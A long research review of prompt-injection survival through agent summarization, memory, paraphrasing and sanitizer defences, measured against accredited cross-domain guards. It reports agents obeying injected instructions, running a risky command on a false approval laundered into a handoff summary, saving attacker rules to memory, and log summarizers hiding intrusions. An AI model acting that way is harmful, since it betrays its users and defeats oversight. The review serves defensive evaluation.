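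Accreditation applies to particular types of data because each filter handles only the formats its programmers wrote it for. The tests that the buying office's guard passed on PDFs would be little help in deciding whether it could safely let video through. A single filter for every kind of content would avoid the need for several approvals, but it would be much harder to check. Gehani and Ciocarlie (2012), in *Composing Cross-Domain Solutions*, write that filters should be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A single large filter quickly becomes too complex for this as the content and its context become more varied, so they consider building from smaller parts instead.

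The setting matters because it determines who can attack the guard and what they could reach. According to DISA's *DISN Glossary*, each connection has a Cross Domain Appendix that records its security requirements, technical solution, testing and compliance. One recent authorization covered Amazon's cross domain solution within DISA's own Citadel environment. Mohseni (2025) describes the solution as replacing methods such as copying data onto CDs by hand (*DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*).

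Briefings from Adam and the Defense Department's policy set out what happens after various changes:

| What changes | What follows |
|---|---|
| A developer builds a new guard | A laboratory tests all its features, including any the customer does not plan to use |
| A developer modifies an approved guard | A laboratory tests every change since the previous test |
| A developer fixes a problem that testers found | A laboratory tests the fix |
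| An office installs an approved guard at a new site | Testers assess it there, and officials make a new decision |
| An approved guard moves to the "sunset" list | Its users replace it within a period they agree with officials |
| Someone finds a guard operating outside its approved configuration | The office reports it immediately, and officials decide whether to disconnect it |

Identical installations are a partial exception. The Army lets guards built for one kind of platform, such as the Abrams tank, share a single record that includes the number in operation. Loughry found that this approach also works for small ships of the same class, but generally not for aircraft carriers or ground stations, because their local networks differ too much.

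Adam says that operators must patch a guard regularly for as long as it is in use, because attackers keep finding new flaws. But each patch moves the software further from the version the laboratory tested. Operators must therefore either delay a patch and leave a known flaw open, or install it immediately and rely on code the laboratory may not have examined.

Loughry describes an aircraft carrier that waited almost 17 months for an upgraded guard, mostly because of certification testing. The USS Theodore Roosevelt came into port in 2007 for nine months of maintenance, during which it was due to receive the upgrade. The guard's certified operating system would not run on the current version of its processor, in which the manufacturer had replaced aluminium connections with copper. The operating system's certificate covered only older machines that were no longer on sale. The project briefly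 considered buying used ones, but nobody could establish where they had been. Changing the operating system meant certifying the guard again. The ship sailed without the upgrade, and installers and testers later flew out to it at sea.

### What the public record shows

Accreditation is slow and expensive. Adam estimates that developing a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Loughry describes projects that take years and cost hundreds of thousands or millions of pounds. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense expected the new requirements to improve security, but also to affect cost and performance and drive some vendors out of the market. If many left, guard designers would have less independent code to choose from.

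Loughry thinks some of the expense adds little protection. When a guard has several data owners, each owner's accreditor may ask for a separate round of tests, and the same contractors often carry them out using similar or identical procedures. Certifiers and accreditors seem to confuse this repetition with defence in depth, which means protecting a system in several different ways. A contractor who repeats the same test on the same guard will probably miss the same flaws, whereas with two independently written filters, one may block what the other misses. Loughry had access to records from the defence company Lockheed Martin, but the main evidence comes from two case studies of a single product, so the problem may be better or worse elsewhere.

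In one of those case studies, a product with a successful record of nearly 20 years failed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Its developer had no experience with the standard, and a different version of the product passed a separate certification. A failed evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a guard is unsafe, since it may also reflect how well the developer understands the test.

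There is stronger evidence that approved practice has had weaknesses. The Army's policy states that past guards were "deficient from a development, deployment and use perspective", and describes a revised Raise the Bar strategy from November 2017. It also refers to a 2023 emergency directive on reducing the risk of cross domain solutions for networks accessible from the internet. The directive's title suggests that officials saw a serious problem well after the requirements had become stricter. The directive is on a government network, so the public can't tell whether someone had exploited a flaw or officials acted as a precaution.

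Much of the other evidence is also on government networks. Adam lists six documents from the NSA's office, including the Raise the Bar requirements and the testing procedure, and directs readers to a government network for all of them. The Army says the list of approved guards is on SIPRNet, which carries secret information. Owl Cyber Defense calls laboratory assessment unusually opaque, although it has an interest in the process looking rigorous.

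The public mostly learns of individual results from the companies whose guards pass. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* reports that one guard had passed its laboratory assessment and was waiting to join the baseline. The company's *Owl’s XD Bridge ST™ Achieves National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office* (2025) reports another pass in November 2025. Companies have little reason to announce failures, so these releases do not show how many guards fail or how many flaws the testers find.

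Secrecy helps protect approved guards, since a list of their flaws would be very useful to an attacker. But it also means that these public sources contain no figure for how often an accredited guard lets an attack through, so there is nothing to compare with the attack success rates that researchers publish for AI agent defences. The public case for guards rests mainly on their design, such as the small set of files that content reconstruction can produce, and on independent testers' attempts to break them.

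## Do injected instructions survive summarization by another agent?

Many injected instructions survive summarization, though the outcome depends on which model writes the summary, what the instruction asks for and how much work the attacker put into it. A guard's designers can work out in advance which files it could produce, but nobody can do this for a model that writes free text. Researchers therefore plant instructions in the text the model reads and check what the next agent receives or does.

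### Why a summary drops some instructions and keeps others

Suppose the supplier's page contains an instruction for any AI agent reading it to order from this supplier and skip the usual quotes. The research agent might leave it out of its summary because the company asked about prices and delivery times. It might also recognize the instruction as an attack and either drop it or mention it as a warning.

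But the paragraph could also look relevant, since a purchasing agent presumably needs to know how to order. A model that tries to capture every relevant detail, as Anthropic advises, may include it. Or the research agent might itself obey the paragraph and write whatever summary the supplier wants.

An instruction can also survive in part. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), summarizing and paraphrasing can weaken an attack's claims of authority, drop procedural details, or remove the request to pass the attack on. An attack that has to spread through many agents needs most of these parts. The supplier needs much less, because "order from this supplier" is short and still works without the details.

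Whether an injected instruction survives also depends on the purpose of the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) documents a coding agent that read a setup guide on an attacker's website. The guide included a claim that the user had already approved a risky command. The agent refused to run the command and wrote its own condensed copy of the guide without that claim. Less than two minutes later, the agent's software had a model write a handoff summary of the whole session, which listed the approval as the user's own. The agent then ran the command. Approvals are irrelevant to a list of setup steps, but a handoff summary should preserve them.

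### The summarizer as a target

An attack can succeed without the instruction reaching the second agent if the first agent obeys it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that help security analysts by reading computer logs, where an intruder can influence some of the entries. The models were substantially more vulnerable when summarizing than when classifying. A model that summarizes has to decide what is important, what to leave out and how to express uncertainty, and an attacker can influence each of these choices.

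Under one attack, 96% of the summaries left out the intrusion, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act, though none explicitly labelled the activity harmless. Restricting the model's free text reduced that share to 38%, but the model could still choose a template that made the log look harmless. A monitor that searched only for explicit "harmless" labels would have missed nearly all successful attacks.

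An experiment that looks only for surviving instructions would count slanted summaries like these as clean. Other experiments measure only whether the summarizer obeys the injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) took 100 distinct injections from real web pages, had models summarize the pages, and checked by hand whether each model followed the injection or pointed it out. This is useful for judging the summarizer, but it doesn't measure what a second agent would do with the summary.

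### A marker tracked from web page to action

If a second agent never carries out an attack, the summary may have dropped the instruction, or the agent may have received it and refused. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, separated these cases by putting a random code in each attack and recording how far the code travelled. There were four stages:

1. Exposed: the code appears in something a tool returns to the first agent.
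2. Persisted: the first agent writes the code into shared memory.
3. Relayed: the second agent reads it there.
4. Executed: the code appears in an outgoing action, such as a report to the attacker's address.

Wang made 950 runs with five models in March and April 2026, 764 with plain text and 186 with documents or audio. The attacker controlled only the material an agent read, and wanted the agent to send an unauthorized report while still finishing its legitimate task. In the two-agent relay, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, and the second agent worked from that summary.

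| Model in both positions | Attacked runs | Marker entered shared memory | Marker reached an outgoing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All five models read the marker in every run, so the differences arose when they wrote the summary. Whenever the marker got into shared memory, it also reached an outgoing action.

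Wang's headline figure for the two Claude models covers more runs, with 0 successes in 164, and Wang attributes this result to the summarizing step. But the figure pools four kinds of attack, and one agent summarized for another only in the 40 relay runs in the table. In the other runs, an agent read the instruction in planted memory or a tool's output, or the instruction told it to acquire extra permissions first. The permissions attack succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs across all five models, so Claude's resistance to it is not very informative.

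Some of the totals also disagree. GPT-4o-mini has 28 successes in 56 runs in the results by type of attack, but a 53% success rate over 60 runs in the overall result. The discrepancies are small and don't affect the relay counts.

### How far the relay counts can be trusted

Forty clean summaries out of 40 are good evidence that some models leave out an obvious instruction when they summarize. Wang's instructions were explicit, undisguised commands, though, and nobody revised them after seeing what the summaries left out. Every run also used the same type of task, summarizing a document and emailing the result.

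Because the marker tests only for exact copying, it is a poor test of influence. If the first agent dropped the marker but kept the instruction in new words, Wang's software would record the summary as clean. It would even miss a report sent to the attacker's address if the report did not contain the marker.

The marker can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In a version of the relay that started from a PDF with visible injected text, GPT-4o-mini passed the marker to a second copy of itself in all three runs, but the second copy never acted on the injected instruction. When DeepSeek wrote the memory instead, GPT-4o-mini acted on the instruction in all three runs. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini kept the marker but paraphrased the instruction into something too weak to work.

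Wang also paired Claude Haiku with GPT-4o-mini. When Haiku wrote the memory, the marker never got into it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote it and Haiku read it, the attack succeeded in two runs out of three. Wang concludes that Claude protects against the attack only when it is the writer, and recommends using a model with a good safety record wherever one agent writes for another.

The recommendation is reasonable, but three runs per pairing are far too few to establish the difference, and Wang calls the result a hypothesis. The result also doesn't fit well with another of Wang's experiments. When Wang planted an instruction directly in memory, Haiku read it in 20 runs and never carried it out. DeepSeek likewise ignored planted memory in all 24 runs, yet the attack succeeded in all eight of its relay runs, where the second agent also read from memory. Perhaps models are more likely to act on a note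 from another agent than on a planted record. That would make summaries less safe to rely on, but Wang did not test this.

### Defences that watch the wrong channel

Wang tested three defences, separately and then together: a keyword filter on what agents save to memory, a separate model that screens outgoing queries, and delimiters around tool output. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, every attack through tool output or the two-agent relay still succeeded. The delimiters also reduced GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate from 63% to 50%.

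According to Wang, each defence covered a different channel from the one the attack used. The screening model examined outgoing queries, but the attack arrived in incoming text. The keyword filter examined what agents wrote to memory, so it missed any instruction the attacker had already put there. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes the same problem for messages between agents, where attacks succeeded 31% of the time on internal channels that input filters never inspect.

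The explanation is incomplete because Wang does not account for a difference between the text and PDF relays. In the text relay, the first agent's summary should have passed straight through the keyword filter, and the attack still succeeded. In the PDF relay, the same filter blocked the attack in all 12 runs. The broader point still seems right, since a defence that has passed tests on one channel may do nothing on another, even against an attacker who isn't trying to evade it.

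### Longer chains and optimized attacks

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) sent attacks down chains of agents. The first agent read a document, email or web page, and later ones had roles such as strategist, summarizer, editor and writer. Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 360 pairs of a user request and an attack involving a scam, malware or manipulated content. They compared ordinary injected instructions with self-replicating ones, which also include a command for each agent to pass the attack on.

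When agents could see only part of the earlier conversation, ordinary injected instructions often failed to get past the second agent. Self-replicating ones spread further, but their success rate was about 20% lower than when all the agents shared the full history. With a shared history, a later agent can read the attacker's original words even if the summary left them out. A company that gives its purchasing agent both the summary and the research agent's full log therefore loses much of whatever protection the summary offers.

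*AgentWorm* (2026) found a similar difference between copying and rewriting. Attacks carried in files stayed almost perfectly intact over any number of steps, but those that a model had to rewrite lost meaning, which limited how far they could spread without help.

An attacker can try to prevent this loss by optimizing the text to survive. A Berkeley team, Michael Mahoney, Benjamin Erichson and Zhipeng Wei, tested this and described the results in two undated quarterly reports on SoS-VO, a website for security research. In the earlier report, the team wrote that summarizing agents often dilute or neutralize ordinary injections, but that optimized ones survived in initial experiments. But after fuller tests, the team wrote in the later report that the optimized attacks worked in very shallow systems and did worse in systems with two or more layers of agents, which often diluted or removed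 them. The team called the systems "surprisingly robust". Neither report gives success rates or names the models, and the team does not seem to have published a paper on the experiments.

The type of optimization may explain the failure. The team adapted a method that adjusts a string piece by piece until a model responds as the attacker wants. Such strings tend to depend on their exact characters, which a summary replaces. An attack optimized for its meaning might survive better.

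In *CPInj*, Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case, in which several organizations improve a shared prompt together. Each sends a revised version to a central server, which joins or summarizes the versions and returns the result for another round. Repeated rewriting diluted ordinary injections, so Liao and colleagues had a language model revise their attack in plain language, partly to help it keep its priority when the versions were merged. Across GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, this attack persisted over several rounds and beat two existing attack methods in most settings. One of those methods was a variant of the one that the Berkeley team adapted. None of the four existing detectors tested consistently restored normal performance.

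The supplier's task is harder in one respect, because the server in this experiment is meant to receive instructions from every participant and preserve them, whereas a research agent is meant to find information on a supplier's page. But the supplier can also optimize for meaning, and needs only a commercial model and some patience to do so.

Attackers can also design an attack so that only part of it has to survive summarization. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a separate AI assistant. The assistants never communicated directly, so an attack could spread only if one assistant remembered it and wrote it into a document that another later read. The researchers found that the assistants degraded the attack at every step by summarizing, paraphrasing and omitting parts of it. In the main experiments, each assistant therefore had to remember only the attacker's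 goal and a short instruction to send new documents through an outside service, which added the full attack back in. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, this attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants and travelled up to eight steps. Blocking access to outside services would stop this version.

The blog post *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* describes a study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which some instructions survived 20 steps between agents. A brief warning in the system prompt reduced transmission to almost nothing, even against more than 150 variants that the researchers had evolved to overcome it. If that result holds elsewhere, warning a summarizer to expect attacks may do more to stop injected instructions than summarizing does.

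### When the summary becomes a memory

An agent that saves notes for later sessions is also summarizing for another agent, its future self. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared raw and rewritten notes in *Zombie Agents*. Their agents, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, visited an attacker's pages during ordinary tasks and then worked on 20 unrelated ones. During the later tasks, the agents carried out the attacker's command about 77% of the time when their memory kept the raw history, about 12% when they stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when they condensed their experience into lessons.

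Rewriting therefore prevented most of the attacks. Yang and colleagues still don't regard it as a valid defence, because an instruction that does get through can become a permanent rule in the agent's memory. The remaining risk also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker publishes ten pages, and each independently has a 12% chance of getting an instruction into memory. The chance that at least one succeeds is

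1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a model that recognizes one attack will probably recognize a similar one. Even so, these odds are unacceptable for a guard.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found much higher survival. The researchers built 288 test cases, 192 of which hid an instruction in outside content such as an imported expense file. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent read the content in the first session. The researchers then removed it and gave the agent a legitimate task in a new session. They counted an instruction as retained if its complete meaning was present, even if the agent had reworded it, so they could detect survival that a literal marker would miss.

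Across the four combinations, agents retained the hidden instruction in 75% to 92% of attempts. When they retained it, they followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. Multiplying these two rates for each combination gives an overall success rate of 49.5% to 62.5%. In more than half of the sessions that began with a retained instruction, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and did nothing that looked abnormal.

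These rates are probably higher than the supplier could expect. The first session's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, so the attacker's rule fit the request. The researchers could also prompt the agent once more if it did not save the rule. In *Zombie Agents*, the user asked for something unrelated to the attack text, which was long and conspicuous. The two studies are consistent if agents mostly keep whatever seems to belong to the task.

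Other results in *MemHarmBench* support this. When the attacker's preferred product was more relevant to the user's request, retention rose by 30 percentage points in OpenClaw and 25 in Claude Code. When a label on the instruction conflicted with the record it was supposed to apply to, retention fell by 20 points. The instruction's position in the source can also matter. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that between 59.6% and 73.3% of instructions entered memory, depending on their position.

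### Do newer models remove more?

The models in Wang's relay are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment stage by stage with models from late 2026. The closest test of a newer Claude model is in *MemHarmBench*. A seller's web page contained a request for the agent to remember to rank one product first in future, although that product had the lowest score. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, saved the request in 60% of runs when the request appeared as text. In a later session, it put the product first in 42.5% of runs, compared with 2.5% after a clean page.

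Haiku 4.5 had removed every instruction in Wang's relay. The newer model isn't necessarily worse, because the two attacks asked for very different things. One asked for a report to be sent to an unknown address, which looks like theft. The other asked for a product to be ranked first, which looks like a preference and is much closer to what the supplier in the purchasing example would ask for.

Dabirsiaghi tested whether repeated summarizing would remove a false claim of approval from a session, using recent models from three companies and the summarizing prompts of three coding agents. A model summarized the session, then summarized the result, and so on for five rounds. Depending on the prompt, 72%, 89% or 94% of the first summaries contained the claim. These figures were the same in every later round, although the wording of the summaries changed each time. The Berkeley team, by contrast,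 found that extra layers dilute an attack. Perhaps the results differ because a handoff summary is meant to preserve approvals, while agents with separate roles keep only what their own role requires.

Claude Opus 5 refused to summarize an openly malicious session in 10 of 18 attempts, while the GPT and GLM models never refused. A refusal stops the attack but leaves the next agent without a summary. If the research agent summarizes several pages together, a supplier could exploit this to keep a rival's page from being considered.

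Dabirsiaghi also measured dilution in long sessions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the false approval got into every summary, whatever the length of the session. The next agent ran the attacker's command in five out of five runs when the session was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two out of five at about 263,000 tokens. A separate measurement found that the approval was less prominent in summaries of longer sessions. This dilution offers little security benefit, because summarizing weakened the user's real approvals as much as the attacker's false ones. When the user had actually given permission, the agent also ran the command in five out of five runs in the short session and two out of five in the long one.

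## Do paraphrasing and purpose-built sanitizers withstand attackers who adapt?

Neither paraphrasing nor purpose-built sanitizers reliably withstand attackers who adapt. Paraphrasing stops most attacks that depend on exact characters, but an attacker who writes in ordinary language and keeps revising can get past it almost every time. Sanitizers built to remove attacks do better. Several have brought attack success close to zero on standard tests, but let through far more once researchers strengthened the attacks. The defences in this section exist to remove attacks, so they are a fairer test of whether anyone can sanitize language than the relay experiments, in which agents summarized to save space and any protection was a side effect.

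### What a paraphrase removes

In a paraphrasing defence, a second model rewords everything the agent retrieves before the agent reads it. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trace the idea to a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who wanted to stop attacks that end in a string of meaningless characters. Attackers find these strings with an automated search that tries combinations until the target model misbehaves. The strings tend to work only in their exact form, and a model that restates the text will not reproduce them. Content reconstruction removes malformed bytes from a photograph in much the same way.

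The resemblance ends when the harm is in the content itself. If the supplier's page contains an instruction for AI agents to order without asking for other quotes, a faithful paraphrase will keep that instruction in different words. It will also keep a false delivery time. A paraphraser could protect the purchasing agent by leaving these sentences out, but it would need some way to decide which ones to omit.

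A paraphrasing model that recognizes a malicious request may refuse to reword it, so the request never reaches the agent. Shi and colleagues count this as an extra layer of filtering. But a paraphraser, like a summarizer, can also obey the attack. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) write in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that paraphrasing models frequently carry out the injected task instead of rewording it.

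### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

The most informative tests of paraphrasing used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. In the scenario, a user who has already mentioned a passport number asks Gemini to summarize a calendar invitation. The attacker wrote the invitation to try to make Gemini copy the passport number into the event's description.

Shi and colleagues generated the attacks with three automated methods. Beam Search looks for strings of random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP have a language model write and revise attacks in ordinary language. The attacker can't see the user's conversation, so each method had to find a single text that worked across many conversations. The researchers then reported how often each method's best text succeeded in conversations set aside for testing.

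They first developed the attacks against Gemini with no defence and ran them unchanged against the paraphraser. They then developed new attacks with the paraphraser in place.

| Attack method | No defence | Paraphrasing, static attack | Paraphrasing, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
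| TAP (ordinary language) | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing did most against random tokens, as its inventors expected, and hardly anything against the adaptive version of TAP.

Oddly, adapting made the other two attacks less effective. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system gives the search a poor signal to follow. This makes sense if the paraphraser rewords every attempt a little differently, since a small improvement in the attack might not show up in the result. The search would then miss a strong attack that exists. A real attacker would use whichever version of an attack worked better. Taking the better version of each, the three methods succeeded 17.6%, 53.0% and 95.2% of the time, and an attacker needs only one of them.

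Paraphrasing had looked much better in the team's earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, from 2024. These used only static attacks, in which the attacker tried to obtain the passport number by email. On the smaller Flash model, paraphrasing reduced Actor Critic's success rate from 97.6% to 1% and Beam Search's from 84.4% to 0%. On the larger Pro model, both rates fell from over 98% to below 1%. TAP still succeeded 40% of the time on Flash and 36.4% on Pro, although the team's discussion describes the result as "close to zero across all attacks".

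Adaptation may not explain all of the contrast between the two sets of tests, because the model and the scenario changed too. Even the static version of TAP succeeded 77.4% of the time on Gemini 2.0, about twice its rate on Gemini 1.5. Shi and colleagues note that defences often performed quite differently on the two generations, and recommend retesting them with each new model.

The team also checked whether paraphrasing harmed ordinary work. Gemini 1.5 summarized 1,000 spam emails using ten different prompts, and an automated rater scored the summaries. The average score rose slightly with paraphrasing, from 0.287 to 0.305 on Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 on Pro. These gains are small compared with the spread of the scores, which suggests that paraphrasing did no measurable harm. But spam emails contain few details that matter. Shi and colleagues expect paraphrasing to do more damage to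 complicated text, and say their data may not have captured it. A purchasing agent, for example, needs the exact part number and conditions attached to a price, which are easy to lose in rewording.

Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the agent cannot start until the paraphraser has finished. A classifier that only looks for attacks can run at the same time as the agent.

### A false claim comes through

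*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing against an attacker who wants the model to accept a claim, whereas Google's attackers wanted it to take an action.

Chen and colleagues attacked a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the best matches to a language model. The attacker could add one document to the collection, without knowing what users would ask or which models the system used. The document gave a false version of a fact, and an automated process revised it until it was easy to find and persuasive. They ran 1,000 trials with biomedical literature, using GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, to write the answers.

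The search returned the false document in 75.7% of trials, and 78.3% of the answers in those trials repeated the false claim. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the retrieved documents before the answering step, the share of answers repeating the claim fell by about four percentage points, to 74.4%. Nobody had adapted the attack to get around paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing made one older attack, Corpus Poisoning, more successful. The attack inserts strings of tokens that make a document easier for the search to find but unpleasant to read. Answers repeated its false claims 37.6% of the time without paraphrasing and 45.6% of the time with it, although the search returned the documents equally often in both cases. Perhaps the paraphraser made the claims more believable by tidying up the garbled text.

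Asking a model to spot the false documents didn't help much either. GPT-4o mini caught 86.4% of the Corpus Poisoning documents but only 2.6% of those from *MIRAGE*. A false statement is hard to tell from a true one when both are well written. The supplier's false delivery time is even harder to catch, because it is a single number on an otherwise accurate page.

### Four ways to cut out an attack

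A purpose-built sanitizer tries to remove the attack and keep everything else, which a faithful paraphraser can't do. It can run on a different model from the agent, and *PISanitizer* (2025) gives the example of a small open model in front of GPT-5. A sanitizer lets the agent keep working with the remaining text, unlike a detector that blocks the whole page.

Designers disagree about how to find the text that should go.

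*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one at Google DeepMind) uses an ordinary language model to check text for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. A simple program then finds the copied words in the original and deletes them, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. The model also sees the user's task, so it can flag a request that looks harmless but is unrelated to what the user wants.

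*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) applies the security principle that data should not contain executable instructions. It removes every instruction meant for an AI system, so it doesn't have to decide which ones are malicious, and it keeps instructions meant for human readers. It uses a small classifier, trained mostly on ordinary examples rather than attacks, to label each token. The classifier cannot follow instructions, so an attacker can't order it to do anything, but they can still try to fool it.

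Datta and colleagues built SONAR on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. SONAR scores each sentence against the user's request and against nearby sentences. It then removes the sentences that conflict with the request, along with any closely connected neighbours. This helps when an attack spans several sentences and only one is obviously out of place. SONAR's scoring model also cannot follow instructions, including any an attacker puts in the text.

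The Sanitizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) is a language model that receives the user's task and a tool's output, then rewrites the output without the suspicious content. It comes closest to content reconstruction, because the agent reads only the new text. But unlike a reconstruction program, which can build only a limited set of files, the Sanitizer can write any text.

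All four would probably remove a crude instruction to buy from the supplier, but none is designed to remove the false delivery time, because it fits the buyer's request and is neither an instruction nor addressed to an AI.

### Near-perfect scores on the standard test

Most of these teams used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent handles email, banking, travel and workplace chat while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The table gives results for AgentDojo's standard attacks, with utility measured during the attacks. Attacks and settings differed between teams, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

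| Sanitizer | Agent's model and release year | Attack success, without → with | Utility under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 54.5% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 72.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained version | GPT-4o (2024) | 34.7% → 3.5% | 46.9% → 63.8% |
| CommandSans, retrained version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 5.0% → 0.7% | 82.1% → 79.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained version | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 16.0% → 0.8% | 64.6% → 59.0% |
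| Sanitizer | GPT-4o (2024) | 57.7% → 0.0% | 50.0% → 69.2% |

Sanitizing can raise utility under attack because an agent that never sees the injected instruction is more likely to finish its real task. Without an attack, it sometimes lowers utility. The Sanitizer reduced GPT-4o's completion of ordinary tasks from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer in place, and attributed two of the failures to the Sanitizer deleting necessary information and seven to the agent's own mistakes. Adding a second filter, which strips private details from what the agent sends to its tools, cut completion to 58.4%.

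Das and colleagues report no significant loss of utility, but with no attack, completion fell by about four points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose by about eight with GPT-4o.

PromptArmor depends heavily on the model it uses to identify injected text. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, it wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean text, and 6.8% of attacks still succeeded. Shi, Zhu and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage because the defence should improve automatically as models do.

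Datta and colleagues report that, in tests on several models and datasets, SONAR reduced attack success to nearly zero and beat nine other defences. They also tested it against an adaptive attack that searches for strings to mislead the scoring model. In Google's tests, searching for strings was the weakest method against paraphrasing, and writing in ordinary language was the strongest. A harder test for SONAR would use fluent sentences that seem to belong to the user's task.

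### What the standard test misses

Bhagwatkar and colleagues question their own result of zero. They argue that the benchmarks are too easy, partly because the attacks rely on fixed tags and phrases that a model can readily recognize. They also found that the Sanitizer's certainty about the words it was writing was almost the same with and without an attack in the text, which they take as a sign that the existing attacks are easy to identify.

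They also found scoring faults that can make a defence look better than it is, or an agent look worse. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Other tasks count as failures if the agent does the right thing and then sends one extra message. Correcting these faults raised an undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, places the attacker's tools among those the agent is using, even when the agent did not choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

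They then built a harder test with three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed:

1. An existing AgentDojo attack.
2. Seven fixed templates that disguise the instruction as harmless, trustworthy-looking information about the data, sometimes next to an obvious attack that serves as a decoy.
3. A language model that knows about the defence and revises the attack up to ten times, using the results of earlier attempts.

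On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, known as the Slack suite, the stages added up as follows:

| Defence | Stage 1 | Added by stage 2 | Added by stage 3 | Total attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Only the third stage is adaptive, and most of PromptArmor's failures came in the earlier stages, from templates that anyone could write once and reuse. These failures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Shi, Zhu and colleagues that PromptArmor is robust to adaptive attacks, though it may be robust to the attacks they tried and not to these templates. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also developed the competing defence, and say they could not fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results. Their figure for PromptArmor would be more convincing if it came from a team without a competing defence.

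Their explanation for the gap is plausible, however. PromptArmor has to recognize an attack before it can delete anything, so a well-disguised attack gets through. The Sanitizer rewrites everything with the user's task in view, and may leave out a disguised instruction because the task doesn't need it. Rebuilding a file gives guards a similar advantage over scanning it for known threats. But 30% is still very high for a defence that had scored zero on the standard attacks.

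### People and programs that adapt

Das and colleagues tested CommandSans against human experts. The experts could read the source code, see exactly which parts of their text the classifier had removed, and revise their attacks as often as they liked, but they could not see the classifier's trained weights. Each attack was a single email to an agent that would summarize the user's inbox. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time with no defence and 2.8% with CommandSans.

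The experts found two ways to get past the classifier. One exploited how it divides words into tokens, and the researchers retrained it to resist this. The other, which appeared in only one of 360 submissions, rephrased the instruction so that it no longer looked like one. Das and colleagues accept that this limits any defence that looks for instructions. When they replayed the attacks against the retrained version, 1.7% still succeeded. That is about six submissions, so the single rephrased attack cannot account for all of them.

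This is a strong result, since the attackers were experts who could adapt to what the classifier removed. But they had narrow goals, such as making the agent send an email to a particular address, which are hard to describe without writing something that resembles an instruction. A supplier who wants to look like the best choice has many more ways to do so without writing anything like an instruction.

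CommandSans was also less effective outside ordinary prose. The original version reduced attack success with GPT-4o from 57.1% to 13.8% on BIPIA, a benchmark that places attacks in several kinds of document. But it made almost no difference on questions about computer code, where it removed the malicious instructions and left the malicious code that came with them.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares ten existing defences with its own. Its adaptive attacks come from AutoDojo, a program that repeatedly rewrites an attack and tries it on the defended agent. The agent in the table runs on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model.

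| Defence | How it works | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| DataFilter | A trained language model strips out instructions | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | A classifier flags injected text | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| PromptLocate | Finds the injected part of the text | 43.8% | 21.0% | 60.5% |
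| CAD, the team's own | A classifier removes sentences | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

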